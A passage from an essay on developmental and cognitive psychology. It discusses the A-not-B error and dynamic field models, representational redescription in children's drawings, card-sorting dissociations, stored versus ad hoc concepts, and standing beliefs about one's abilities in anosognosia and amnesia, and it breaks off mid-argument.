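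A small change is enough to make the model behave like an older infant. In a young infant, the peak at B fades once the cue is gone. If active plans support their neighbours more strongly, the peak can last without any input, and the infant will reach to B after a long wait. Spencer and colleagues call the younger infant's peak self-stabilised and the older infant's self-sustaining.

Schöner's *Dynamic Field Theory A not B* describes tests of the model on a robot vehicle that turned towards one of two coloured flags. To make the robot "older", the researchers raised its resting level, which brought its plans closer to the threshold. With a resting level of −11, it turned correctly when there was no delay, was at about chance after two seconds, and went back to A after three. At −9 it was still correct after three seconds, and at −7 it was correct after eleven. Infants also cope with longer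 delays as they get older.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation shows how the timing works. Suppose a cue at B starts with a strength of 1 and decays with a time constant of 3 seconds, so that its strength after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/3}$. The memory of A stays at 0.4. The infant reaches to whichever side is stronger when the lids come within reach. The two are equal when

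$$e^{-t/3} = 0.4, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 3\ln\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 2.7 \text{ seconds}$$

After two seconds the cue still has a strength of 0.51 and the infant reaches to B. After three seconds it has fallen to 0.37 and she reaches to A, although her understanding of objects has not changed.

The same calculation can imitate most of the experiments:

| Case | Cue at B | Memory of A | Time constant | A is stronger after |
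|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.4 | 3 s | 2.7 s |
| Weak cue | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 s | no time at all |
| Striking cue | 2 | 0.4 | 3 s | 4.8 s |
| Change of posture | 1 | 0.1 | 3 s | 6.9 s |
| Older infant | 1 | 0.4 | 10 s | 9.2 s |

This leaves out how plans affect each other, which matters for one of the full model's predictions. Clearfield and colleagues simulated cues with strengths from 4 to 17, each 300 times with no delay and 300 times with a three-second delay. Errors fell gradually as the cue got stronger when there was no delay, but with the delay they stayed high over a wide range of strengths and then dropped fairly suddenly for the strongest cues. Only those cues pushed the peak at B over the threshold, where it began to support itself and so decayed much more slowly.

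The model can also explain why infants sometimes reach to B during the A trials, when the cue is at A, which is easy to dismiss as noise. In the model, such a reach leaves a trace at B, which makes another one more likely and also helps the infant reach correctly when the cue moves to B. In the data Schöner presents, infants do this on 22% of A trials and the model does it on 18%, with one such reach tending to promote the next. An account on which infants simply lack a concept does not explain why one stray reach should affect an infant's next one.

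### Diamond's objections

Diamond, who did not defend Piaget, had argued since the early 1980s that success depends on working memory, to keep the new hiding place in mind, and inhibition, to hold back the habit of reaching to A. She compares this to calling a friend whose phone number has changed. You may remind yourself of the new number on the way to the phone and still dial the old one, and this is more likely if you are distracted or called the old number often. You then know more than you show, and Diamond thinks the same is sometimes true of infants. She complains that Thelen and colleagues dropped her "sometimes" when they quoted her.

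She thinks all their data fit this simpler account. Anything that makes the hiding place harder to remember, or the habit stronger, should produce more errors. She also points out that their model has a memory for the target and a memory for past movements, which correspond directly to the two parts of her explanation.

Several of her objections are about the experiments. She says the toyless task differs too much from the real one. Its lids were brown on a brown background and 12.5 centimetres apart, whereas most researchers used covers that stood out and placed them nearly 30 centimetres apart. Infants had four training trials and six more trials at A, where one or two is typical. The experimenters also moved on to B after a fixed number of trials, even if the infant had just reached to the wrong side. If an infant has not been reaching to A consistently, it is hard to say that the infant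 is persisting with it.

This is a fair criticism of any direct comparison of error rates. It weakens the model less, because the lids and the number of trials are among the model's inputs. Diamond says that many changes that make the task easier only alter how often the error happens or after what delay, without eliminating it, which is also what we would expect from the model.

She also rejects the claim, which she attributes to Thelen and colleagues, that the task must be new to the infant. She tested infants every two weeks for six months, and they kept making the error at every age. Practised older infants made it as reliably as older infants who had never seen the task, though at longer delays than younger infants. This counts against the claim, but the equation has no term for novelty, and Schöner's robot also made the error at longer delays as it got "older". Clumsy reaching cannot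 fully explain the error, since infants of ten to twelve months reach quite well and still make it.

Her evidence on repetition is harder to reconcile with the model, because she found the error as common after one reach to A as after three. A defender could say that one reach is enough if the cue at B has faded almost completely, since even a small trace would then outweigh it. In the illustration, a memory of only 0.1 outweighs the cue after 6.9 seconds. But Diamond and Evans also found that infants made the error just as often when they had only watched the experimenter retrieve the toy at A. As Clearfield and colleagues describe the model, the trace comes from reaching. Perhaps watching somebody else reach activates an infant's own plan and also leaves a trace, but that would be an addition to the model and would need testing.

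Diamond's last line of evidence is that monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fail the task in the same ways and under the same conditions as human infants. Electrical recordings from infants also show changes in the prefrontal cortex that accompany improvement on the task. Thelen and colleagues had questioned whether the error can be used to mark how mature this region is. Even if Diamond is right about the region, its growth could be the cause of the stronger interactions in their model, and the two accounts would then describe the same change at different levels.

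### The replies

The most useful reply came from the experiment with weak cues. If an infant errs because she forgets where the toy is, she should do well when there is no time to forget. Spencer and colleagues say the model predicted that infants would err even with no delay if the cue was weak, and that infants did reach back to A in that condition. Diamond could answer that a weak cue never got into working memory. That may be true, but the model deserves more credit than an explanation that came afterwards, because it produced the prediction before the experiment, together with a more detailed one about how cue and delay would interact.

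Diamond's account is also compatible with the posture result, since standing up could weaken the habit of reaching to A. But one would expect this only if one already thought the habit was tied to the body's position.

Smith also considers the reply, usually supported by looking-time experiments, that infants do have an object concept but the A-not-B task doesn't draw on it. She thinks that positing a concept separate from perceiving and acting explains nothing about how infants search. But every scientific measurement has demands of its own. A thermometer can be slow or badly placed, yet we still believe the room has a temperature apart from the thermometer in it, because different instruments agree once we allow for their faults. Similarly, if infants who succeed at one task involving hidden objects tend to succeed at others with different demands, something they carry from task to task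 is a likely cause. Smith's view looks more plausible if success on one task has little to do with success on the next.

Many researchers already use the A-not-B task to measure lasting abilities. According to *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, it has become one of the most widely used indicators of early executive function, which includes working memory and inhibition. This is much closer to Diamond's view than to Smith's. But the model has also spread, and *Connecting the Dots* applies one version of it to the A-not-B task, remembering locations and telling positions apart, which psychologists previously explained with separate theories.

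The model also may not support the emphasis on the body. *An embodied theory in search of a body* (Munakata, Sahni and Yerys, 2001) questions how embodied the model is. Its equation does not represent the arm. The variable $x$ is the direction of a reach, but the same mathematics would work if it were the direction of a glance or a choice between two buttons. The robot shows that researchers can connect the model to a moving body, and the posture experiment suggests that they should, but neither shows that all knowing depends on the body in this way.

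### What stays in the infant

The model shows that infants can make the A-not-B error without lacking the concept that objects persist, since none of its terms stands for having or lacking that belief. The same simulated infant reaches correctly or incorrectly depending on the cue, the delay and what it has just done. So the error by itself is very weak evidence that an infant thinks a hidden toy has stopped existing.

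But this does not show that infants have no such belief, because a model of reaching can leave out beliefs about objects and still predict reaches well. Smith makes a stronger claim, that the plan to reach "in and of itself" amounts to a belief that objects persist in space and time. This claim is hard to reconcile with her group's toyless experiment. In that experiment, an infant can have the same plan to reach left when both objects are in plain view, and it would be odd to call that plan a belief about things she cannot see.

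The model still depends on a stored memory of past reaches, without which it would not make the error in the usual way. In the illustration, the infant has to retain the 0.4 from one trial to the next. The resting level and the strength of the interactions last much longer. They differ between an eight-month-old and a one-year-old even when both are asleep, and they explain why the older infant would find the toy if someone woke her and hid it. The one-year-old has a competence that the younger infant lacks, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense of a capacity to succeed under the right conditions.

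Smith could accept all this and say that none of it is knowledge of where the toy is, or of anything else. The trace of a reach is tied to the posture in which the infant made it, and the strength of an interaction isn't about toys. On this reading, the infant retains plenty between tasks, but no single item determines whether she will succeed. In the illustration, an infant with a memory of 0.4 finds the toy after two seconds but misses it after three. To predict whether she would succeed, even an infant who could inspect everything stored in her would also need to know how long the adult was going to make her wait.

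## Views between storage and assembly

Someone who has learned a piano piece by playing it through many times may be unable to start in the middle. She seems to have stored knowledge of the middle, since she plays it every time, but she can get to it only by playing what comes before. A better pianist can begin at any bar or turn the piece into variations. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith used learning the piano as an example of how a person can store knowledge and still be unable to use it outside the task in which she learned it.

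### Redescription

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children's knowledge often begins as part of a procedure, and that they later recode it in forms that other mental processes can use. She called this recoding representational redescription. Her book *Beyond Modularity* (1992) sets out four levels of representation, which we can illustrate with a child who has learned the months as a song.

At the implicit level, the child can sing the song but can't use any part of it separately. If someone asks which month comes before September, she has to start at January and sing until she gets there. At the next level, E1, she also has a simpler description of the order that leaves out details such as the tune. Other processes can use this description, so she might start from June or skip every second month, but she can't yet report what she knows. At E2 she is conscious of this knowledge, and at E3 she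 can put it into words. Karmiloff-Smith acknowledged that research had barely touched E2.

On this account, children recode a procedure after they have mastered it, not because it is failing. They keep the original, which is faster, but their performance can get worse for a while. Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar, some with a weight hidden in one end. Four- and five-year-olds did well by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds put every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted block fell off, some said that it couldn't balance. Eight- and nine-year-olds could balance the weighted blocks again.

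If Karmiloff-Smith is right, a child can inspect knowledge without running the procedure only once that knowledge is represented separately from the procedure. The younger children in the block experiment had no such representation, so they would have had to try balancing a block to find out whether they could. The six-year-olds did have one, the idea that things balance in the middle, but it led them to misjudge what they could do. A separate representation is a simplified copy of the knowledge in the procedure, and it may lack the detail that determines success.

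### Houses that don't exist

Her best-known test of the theory used drawing. In *Constraints on representational change* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1990), 54 children aged 4 to 11 each made six drawings. They drew a house and then a house that doesn't exist, and did the same for a man and an animal. By this age most children have a practised way of drawing a house, and drawing one that doesn't exist makes them alter it.

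Nearly all children can change something in their drawings, but the kind of change depends on age. According to the summary of results in *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* (2023), the younger children left parts out or changed their size or shape, drawing houses with no door or with oval windows. Children of eight to ten also moved and turned parts, and added parts from other kinds of thing, such as wings on a house or a horse's legs on a man.

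Karmiloff-Smith also noticed that the younger children tended to make their changes near the end of the drawing. She inferred that they were following a fixed list of movements they could not interrupt, like the pianist who can't start in the middle. When she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, many of them gave the second head its own body.

This part of her account has not held up well. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, re-examined the claim by asking children for a more ordinary drawing, a man with a beard. A beard belongs in the middle of the usual sequence, so a child with a fixed list should have trouble fitting it in. Zhi and colleagues (1997) used the two-headed man in four experiments on how far preschool children could vary their order of drawing. Even three- and four-year-olds can change the most rigid parts of a familiar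 drawing when an adult specifically asks them to, and how rigidly a child draws does not predict how well she can change the drawing. According to *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects* (2023), Karmiloff-Smith herself revised the claim about fixed lists in 1992 and again in 1999.

The change with age is better established. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, reviewed the later experiments and confirmed that older children make more far-reaching changes, but found that the wording of the request matters. This is a serious qualification, because "a house that doesn't exist" is a vague request, and a child who leaves out the door has done what the adult asked. Perhaps she could have added wings but didn't realise she was allowed to.

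Examples can remove some of this vagueness, but they do not seem to have a lasting effect on younger children. In a five-month study of 315 children, 6- to 9-year-olds who were shown pictures of pretend people changed their own drawings straight away. The younger ones later went back to what they had drawn before, while the older ones did not. This fits the idea that a child has to recode her knowledge for herself, although younger children may just forget examples sooner.

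Redescription and soft assembly also make different predictions about context. *The development of context sensitivity in children's graphic copying strategies* (2023) points out that Karmiloff-Smith expects children to become closed to outside influence at certain periods, while they reorganise what they know. Having children copy parts of a pattern in a particular way before they copy the whole should therefore affect some ages much more than others. Dynamic theories predict that this preparation will matter at every age.

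Another weakness is that the term "recoding" is vague. *Decomposing and connecting object representations in 5-to 9-year-old children's drawing behaviour* makes it more definite by proposing that children have to break a whole into parts before they can combine parts of two wholes. To draw a house with a man's legs, for example, a child must first be able to think of the legs separately from the man.

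### Weak and strong memories

Yuko Munakata argues that children's knowledge varies in strength, which explains why they show it in some tasks but not others. An infant may remember a hidden toy well enough to look longer when it fails to reappear, but not well enough to reach for it. If so, we can't say whether she "has" the knowledge without saying what task she needs it for.

In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata, James McClelland and colleagues showed how this could happen in an artificial neural network. The network received a simple scene in which a screen moved in front of a ball, and it had to predict the next moment. Its internal units fed their activity back into themselves, so activity that began when the ball was visible could continue after the screen covered it. At first this activity died away quickly. Training adjusted the connections whenever a prediction was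 wrong, for instance when the network failed to predict that the ball would reappear, and the activity for a hidden ball gradually became stronger.

The researchers treated the network's prediction errors as the counterpart of an infant's surprise. A separate set of units controlled reaching and learned more slowly. For part of its training, the network could therefore reach for a visible ball but not a hidden one, even though it could predict that the hidden ball would reappear. Munakata and McClelland (2003) consider it one of the main contributions of network models to the study of development that they explain such dissociations, in which someone passes one test of a piece of knowledge but fails another.

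This account includes both storage and assembly. The connections last from one trial to the next, but the activity that represents a particular ball behind a particular screen exists only during the task. The network's memory of the hidden ball is itself too weak, so a clumsy reach is not masking complete knowledge.

Munakata and her colleagues tested that last point with seven-month-olds. They taught the infants to get a toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button, and then put the toy behind either a transparent or an opaque screen. The movement was the same in both cases, but the infants used it to get the toy much more reliably when they could see the toy. So the difficulty of the movement can't fully explain why infants fail to search for hidden objects. It might still contribute, because a visible toy is also more tempting and may make a difficult movement seem worth the effort.

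The account assumes that infants pass the looking tests, which Rivera and colleagues dispute for the drawbridge experiment. Also, explaining a failure by a weak memory after the fact is worth little, as is explaining it by task demands. If the theory is used to rank tasks beforehand by how strong a memory they need, hardly any infant should pass a demanding task and fail an easier one.

Munakata's networks have much in common with the dynamic field model, in which a plan to reach also varies in strength and fades. Spencer and Schöner (2003), in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*, use the term "representational states" for passing states of the nervous system, as opposed to "a static thing sitting in the head somewhere". They concede that their approach lacked a well-developed theory of learning, which is where the networks are strongest, and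 predict that the differences between the approaches will largely disappear within 20 years.

### Sorting by the wrong rule

A striking dissociation appears in a card game that Philip Zelazo and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. A child has two trays, one marked with a blue truck and the other with a red star, and a pile of cards that show red trucks and blue stars. A red truck goes in the blue-truck tray in the shape game and in the red-star tray in the colour game.

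Three-year-olds can usually play the first game correctly, whichever game it is. When the adult changes the game, most keep sorting by the old rule, even though the adult repeats the new one before every card. If the adult asks where the red things go in the colour game, they point to the correct tray, but then they put the next red truck in the other one. Laboratories in five countries have seen this pattern.

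It looks as though the children know the new rule but can't act on it. *Age-related Asynchrony of Knowledge and Action* (1991) had already reported that young children were better at answering questions about how to sort than at sorting, and argued that this was not because sorting puts more load on memory.

Munakata and Benjamin Yerys noticed another way in which the question was easier than the sorting. "Where do red things go in the color game?" mentions only colour, while a card with a red truck on it also shows a shape, which the old rule assigns to the wrong tray. They therefore asked where the red truck goes in the colour game. According to Rennie, Bull and Diamond, children who had just played the shape game now got the question wrong as well as the sorting. The gap between knowledge and action disappeared when the question contained the same conflict as the card.

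An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a child who has just changed to the colour game holds the colour rule with a strength of 0.4, and her earlier sorting has left a pull towards shape of 0.6. The question about red things doesn't involve the shape rule, so 0.4 is enough. The red truck involves both rules, so the stronger pull towards shape determines her answer, whether she speaks, points or sorts. If she held the colour rule at 0.8, she would get everything right. In a network that J. Bruce Morton and Munakata built for this task, continuing activity maintains the new rule, while the old rule's pull comes from changes that sorting has made to the connections. The network behaves like an older child when its units sustain that activity more strongly.

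Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) concluded instead, from the same results, that the child remembers the new rule perfectly well but can't pull her attention away from the feature that used to matter. They find it implausible that a child remembers a rule when she answers a question, forgets it a moment later as she sorts, and remembers it again at the next question. But Munakata's account doesn't require the child to forget. The memory can have the same strength throughout and be overridden on some occasions by a stronger competitor.

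The two sides agree that conflict makes the difference, and several other findings fit both accounts. Many three-year-olds persist even when told that they are sorting wrongly. Kirkham and colleagues also recount an experiment in which three-year-olds watched a puppet sort. The children told the puppet it was wrong when it correctly changed to the new rule, and right when it stuck to the old one. Since they were only watching, a motor habit can't explain their mistakes. Kirkham and colleagues found that three-year-olds did better if they named the relevant feature of each card before sorting it. Naming the colour could strengthen the memory of the colour rule, as Munakata would expect, or draw attention away from the shape.

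A later result casts doubt on whether the easy question reveals a memory of the rule. *When seeing is knowing* (2012) reports that children who fail at sorting use the pictures on the trays to answer this question, and guess when the pictures aren't available. A child who hears "Where do red things go?" can look for something red and point to it. On this evidence, the child's apparent memory of the rule was partly an answer she put together from what was in front of her, as Thelen and Smith would have expected.

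Self-assessment has the same problem as the easy question. If an adult asked one of these children whether she could play the colour game, she might recall the rule, or look at the red star, and sincerely say yes. Neither would tell her what she will do when she is shown a red truck. To find out, she would have to consider a particular card with both features, and by then she would have done most of the task.

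### Are concepts stored or built?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree in a similar way about ordinary concepts such as *skunk* and *roof*. In *Context-Independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts*, Lawrence Barsalou (1982) had people read a sentence and then decide as quickly as possible whether the thing it described had a certain property. Only some of the sentences made the property relevant. People were just as quick to confirm that a skunk smells after reading that it was sitting under a tree as after reading that it had stunk out the neighbourhood. But they were quicker to confirm that you can walk on a roof after reading about one creaking under a repairman.

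Barsalou concluded that some properties come to mind whenever we read a word, while others come to mind only in certain contexts. On this intermediate view, a concept has a stored core, and people add to it as the occasion requires. In *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983), he studied categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale, and found that they are much less established in memory than common categories such as fruit. Later he became more sceptical about common categories too. Judgments of how typical a robin is of birds, for example, differ between people, and the same person's judgments change over time and with context. By 1987 he was calling stable concepts in long-term memory an "analytic fiction".

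Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan (2015) took this further in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*. They hold that we construct even concepts like *skunk* and *triangle* each time we use them, from whatever the present cues activate. Lupyan found that people asked to draw a triangle were more likely to draw a regular, symmetrical one than people asked to draw a three-sided polygon, although both descriptions apply to the same shapes. Athanasopoulos has since used the idea to reinterpret research on how the language people speak affects their thinking.

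Edouard Machery took the opposite side in *By Default* (2015), a chapter in the same book. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (Machery, 2009), he had defined a concept as knowledge in long-term memory that we use by default when we make judgments about something. Knowledge is used by default, in his sense, when it comes to mind quickly and regardless of context. He doesn't deny that context adds to this knowledge, but he thinks the addition is not part of the concept.

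The two sides may disagree only about the word "concept". James Genone, reviewing *The Conceptual Mind*, finds each position partly convincing and says that the main question is whether the kinds of knowledge they describe should be called concepts. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, proposes keeping both as stages in the life of a concept, with one thing that lasts in memory and another that forms when a person uses it. Casasanto and Lupyan presumably accept that experience leaves lasting traces in the brain, since otherwise the cues would have nothing to activate.

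But there is a factual disagreement as well, and a little notation makes it clear. Let $a(p, k)$ be how strongly property $p$ comes to mind in the first fraction of a second after someone understands the word "skunk" in context $k$, and let $\theta$ be the level at which it begins to affect what she does. Machery is committed to the first of these claims, and Casasanto and Lupyan to the second:

$$\exists p\ \forall k:\ a(p,k) > \theta \qquad\qquad \forall p\ \exists k:\ a(p,k) \le \theta$$

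On the first view, at least one property, perhaps the smell, comes to mind in every context, whereas on the second, every property, even the smell, fails to come to mind in some context. Barsalou tested each property in only two contexts, so the experiment does not show which view is right. An average that stays the same in two contexts might drop in a third.

To separate the two views, researchers would need to list the supposed default properties in advance, then look for contexts where they don't come to mind. For example, they might have people read about a skunk's skeleton in a museum and measure the response early enough to catch a property that comes to mind and is then suppressed. A clear, repeatable failure in even one context would refute Machery's claim for that property. Finding the property in every context tested would not prove the claim, but it would make it hard to believe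 that all those contexts happened to supply the same cue.

Reading a word normally makes it easier to recognise related words just afterwards, even if the reader isn't trying to think about its meaning. But this effect shrinks or vanishes when people have to search the first word for a particular letter. So whether a familiar word brings its usual knowledge to mind depends on what the reader is doing. Machery could reply that someone searching for a letter isn't making a judgment about skunks. That reply is fair, because his definition concerns such judgments, but he would have to say in advance which tasks count. *Abstract concepts, compositionality, and the contextualism-invariantism debate* goes further and argues that both sides have drawn their conclusions from a mistaken picture of the two theories.

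If Machery is right, part of what a person knows about skunks will come to mind however anyone asks, so she can check that part before she has a use for it. If Casasanto and Lupyan are right, she constructs what she knows each time she checks it, and a different question might produce a different answer. The two sides can agree more easily about garage sales. Someone who is asked whether she could name ten things to sell at one probably has no list in memory and would have to start making it. Most people would still say yes before thinking of any items.

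## Self-knowledge as a standing belief about one's abilities

A person who says she could name ten things to sell at a garage sale, before she has thought of one, may be relying on something she already believes about herself. On the standing-belief view, people keep many beliefs of this kind, such as "I can swim" or "I'm hopeless at remembering names", and consult them when a question about their abilities comes up. Someone on a train can say that she can swim just as she can say where her sister lives. She doesn't have to imagine swimming or remember a particular swim.

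People can quickly say whether they can do something even when they are nowhere near the task. A stored belief would explain this, but so would a vague impression of how easy the task sounds, which makes speed weak evidence. People who have lost an ability provide better evidence. Someone who checked her ability each time she was asked should change her answer after losing it, whereas someone relying on a stored belief might not.

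### Patients who don't know they are paralysed

A stroke on one side of the brain can cause hemiplegia, paralysis of the opposite side of the body. Some patients with hemiplegia say they can still move the paralyzed arm, or can do things that need two working hands. Neurologists call this unawareness of the paralysis anosognosia, and it mostly follows damage to the right side of the brain.

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, studied 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia. According to *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, 12 of the 42 with right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their weakness. The researchers asked patients how well they could currently do various one-handed and two-handed tasks, and how they would do the ones they overrated. Patients then attempted three two-handed tasks and rated themselves again.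 They also estimated their verbal fluency and short-term memory before and after being tested on each. Patients did not generally overrate these abilities, so boastfulness or general confusion is unlikely to explain why they overrated the physical tasks.

The researchers also asked how well the examiner could do each task if he were in the patient's condition. Some patients who overrated themselves did not overrate the examiner. A standing belief would explain this difference. Asked about herself, a patient consults an old belief that she can tie her shoelaces. She has no stored belief about how an examiner would manage with one working arm, so she has to work it out, and at some level she knows enough about her condition to answer correctly.

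There are other explanations, however. The patient may find it less painful to admit a disability when talking about somebody else. Or she may answer the question about herself by imagining the movement. If her brain can still plan a movement that her arm can't carry out, she will imagine it succeeding. Her mistake would then come from the imagined movement and would not be evidence of a stored belief.

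She probably hasn't forgotten what the tasks involve. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a test with pairs of drawings, each pairing a one-handed action (combing your hair) with a two-handed one (folding a sheet of paper). Patients judged the difficulty of the actions themselves much as healthy people did. Paralysis alone doesn't produce the mistake either. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021), patients unaware of their paralysis overestimated how well they would do two-handed actions before trying them, significantly more than patients who knew they were paralysed.

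Patients' responses to failed attempts are better evidence for the standing-belief view. Marcel and colleagues found that some patients didn't notice their failures to move. Others noticed but soon forgot, and seemed unable to update their long-term knowledge of their bodies. Only the patients who noticed had a reason to change their minds, and their old belief persisted after they forgot the failure.

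Moro et al. also describe patients who admit they are paralysed but don't expect to fail at particular actions. On the standing-belief view, such a patient has corrected her belief about her arm but not her beliefs about whether she can tie shoelaces or drive a car. Marcel and colleagues, however, found that no single factor accounted for all their patients, so a standing belief may explain only some cases.

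### Knowing what one is like without remembering

People presumably form beliefs about themselves from experience. A woman who thinks she is friendly might have stored that belief as a summary, or she might work it out each time by recalling occasions when she was friendly. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in most people because they have both the summary and the memories, but some people with amnesia have lost the memories.

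The psychologist Endel Tulving studied K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could not recall anything he had ever done. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) recount in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* that Tulving twice asked him which adjectives from a list described him. His two sets of answers agreed with each other 78% of the time and with his mother's description of him 73% of the time.

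Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom tested a patient while she had amnesia and again after her memory returned. W.J. was an 18-year-old student who had hit her head in a fall. Five days later, the researchers read her 24 words and asked her to recall an event from the past six months for each one. She could not recall any, while students without amnesia recalled events for 96% of the words. She also rated how well 80 adjectives described her during her time at college. Four weeks later, when she could remember that time, she rated herself again. Her two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two other students.

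She might have been describing the person she remembered from school. To check this, the researchers had also asked her during the amnesia to rate herself as she was at school. Those ratings correlated at only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college. This suggests that she knew something about her college self in particular, but the difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test. She had also kept many general facts about college, such as her friends' names and which classes she took, and might have based her ratings on those.

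This last explanation is less plausible for D.B., whom Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) describe in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*. He was 78, and after his heart stopped while he was playing basketball, he could not recall any event from his life and had forgotten many general facts. He didn't know what year he was born and thought British explorers had discovered America around 1812. The researchers asked him and his daughter to rate themselves and each other on 60 traits, and did the same with two healthy people his age and their children.

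| Correlation between | D.B. | Healthy parents |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's ratings of self, a week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Parent's and child's ratings of the parent | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Parent's and child's ratings of the child | 0.23 | 0.61 |

D.B. described himself as well as the healthy parents described themselves, but was much worse at describing his daughter. He accepted 14 unflattering words, so he wasn't just choosing flattering ones, and his ratings of himself matched his daughter's ratings of him much better than they matched the other children's ratings of their parents. Klein and colleagues concluded that a person's knowledge of his own traits can survive damage to his memory for events and for other people's traits.

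That could be a set of stored summaries, but D.B. also had evidence about himself that he lacked about his daughter, namely how he felt during the test. If he felt sad or impatient, he could report it without remembering anything, and someone who is often sad may well be sad again a week later. This can't easily explain his knowledge of traits that show only over time, such as being dependable, but it makes the contrast with his daughter weaker evidence for stored summaries.

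A more important limitation is that traits are not abilities. "I am friendly" is a loose generalisation that could be checked only against another person's opinion, whereas "I can swim" is a claim about what would happen in water and can be tested. Klein and colleagues didn't test whether D.B. knew if he could still play basketball. Their correlations would also have been the same if D.B. had rated himself one point higher on every trait. The correlations therefore measure something like discrimination, not overconfidence, which is the main problem with the paralysed patients' beliefs about themselves.

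### Descriptions that go out of date

Someone who can't form new memories may also be unable to learn that she has changed. *Who Are You?* reports on seven people with this kind of amnesia, caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, brain regions important for forming memories. They rated their own personalities five times over a year. Their ratings stayed stable but differed from those of their caregivers. The differences shrank when the caregivers rated what the patients had been like in the past, as one would expect if the patients were describing their earlier selves.

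Dementia could have the same effect. A retired bookkeeper who can no longer add up a bill might describe herself as good with figures because she forgets each mistake soon after making it. But dementia can also impair reasoning and language, so she might instead overrate herself because she misunderstood the question or could not see that her sum was wrong. To separate these causes, a researcher could ask her about skills she lost at different times and skills she never had. An outdated belief should make her overrate the skills she lost more than those she never had.

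### How people form and correct these beliefs

Healthy people are also often wrong about what they know, and trying to use the knowledge can correct them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before.

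Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, again found the illusion for devices in three studies with 607 people. But people's initial ratings may not have been wrong. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?" Someone may truthfully say she understands zips, meaning she can do up a coat, then lower her rating when she realises the question is about the teeth and the slider. Rozenblit and Keil's training should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

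Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. So people can lower their rating of how well they understand zips without finding a gap in their knowledge of zips. Failing to explain one thing may make them doubt a more general belief, that they understand how everyday things work, or it may just make them more cautious with the rating scale.

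Rozenblit and Keil found no such drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. This matters for beliefs about abilities, because knowing how to cook pasta is much closer to an ability than knowing how a zip works. One possible reason for the difference is that most adults have cooked pasta and seen how it turned out, while hardly anyone has had to explain a zip.

Watching someone else perform a skill that people have never tried can raise their confidence without making them any better at it. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed people a short video of a skilled performance either once or 20 times. In the dart experiment, some people predicted their score for a single throw and others made the throw. In the experiments on the moonwalk and a computer game, which involved tracing a maze with reversed controls, the same people predicted and then performed. The moonwalks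 were judged by 100 raters.

| Average score | Predicted, watched once | Predicted, watched 20 times | Actual, watched once | Actual, watched 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0–100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Predictions rose in all three experiments, but actual performance did not change by a statistically reliable amount in any of them. In the tracing game, overconfidence rose from about 8 points to about 19. Another experiment used the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Watching the trick succeed 20 times made people feel they had learned more only if they could see the performer as well as the table. They seem to have learned what the performer did and mistaken that for being able to do it.

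Kardas and O'Brien then looked for a way to correct the illusion. Museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how well they could do it themselves on a seven-point scale. Those who then held the pins for a minute, without juggling, lowered their average rating from 1.85 to 1.40. Neither writing an explanation of how the juggler did it nor reading the weight and size of the pins made a reliable difference. Trying to explain how a zip works tests whether one can explain it, but explaining juggling is a poor test of whether one can juggle, since a person can describe every throw correctly and still drop the pins.

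These experiments may not have measured standing beliefs. Few people have a settled opinion of how well they moonwalk, and the participants gave their predictions straight after the video. They may have judged on the spot from how easy it looked, much as people have a feeling of knowing an answer before they retrieve it. To find out whether watching leaves a lasting belief, researchers would have to ask them again weeks later.

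### Whether an outdated belief was ever knowledge

If a stroke paralyses a patient's arm and she still believes she can tie her shoelaces, one might doubt that she knew it even before the stroke, because although her belief was true then, she would have held it whether or not it was true.

The natural reply is that her belief was knowledge as long as she could keep it up to date. If she had lost the use of her hand before the stroke, she would have found out the next time she tried to pick up a cup, and would have stopped believing that she could tie her shoelaces. The stroke took away her ability to correct the belief as well as her ability to move. Before the stroke, she was more like someone reading a clock that was working then and stopped later.

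I think this reply is right, but it makes the status of a standing belief depend on how often she uses the ability and how quickly it can disappear. Suppose there is a chance $q$ each year that she loses an ability without noticing. If she had it when she last checked, $n$ years ago, and can't regain it without noticing, the probability that she still has it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

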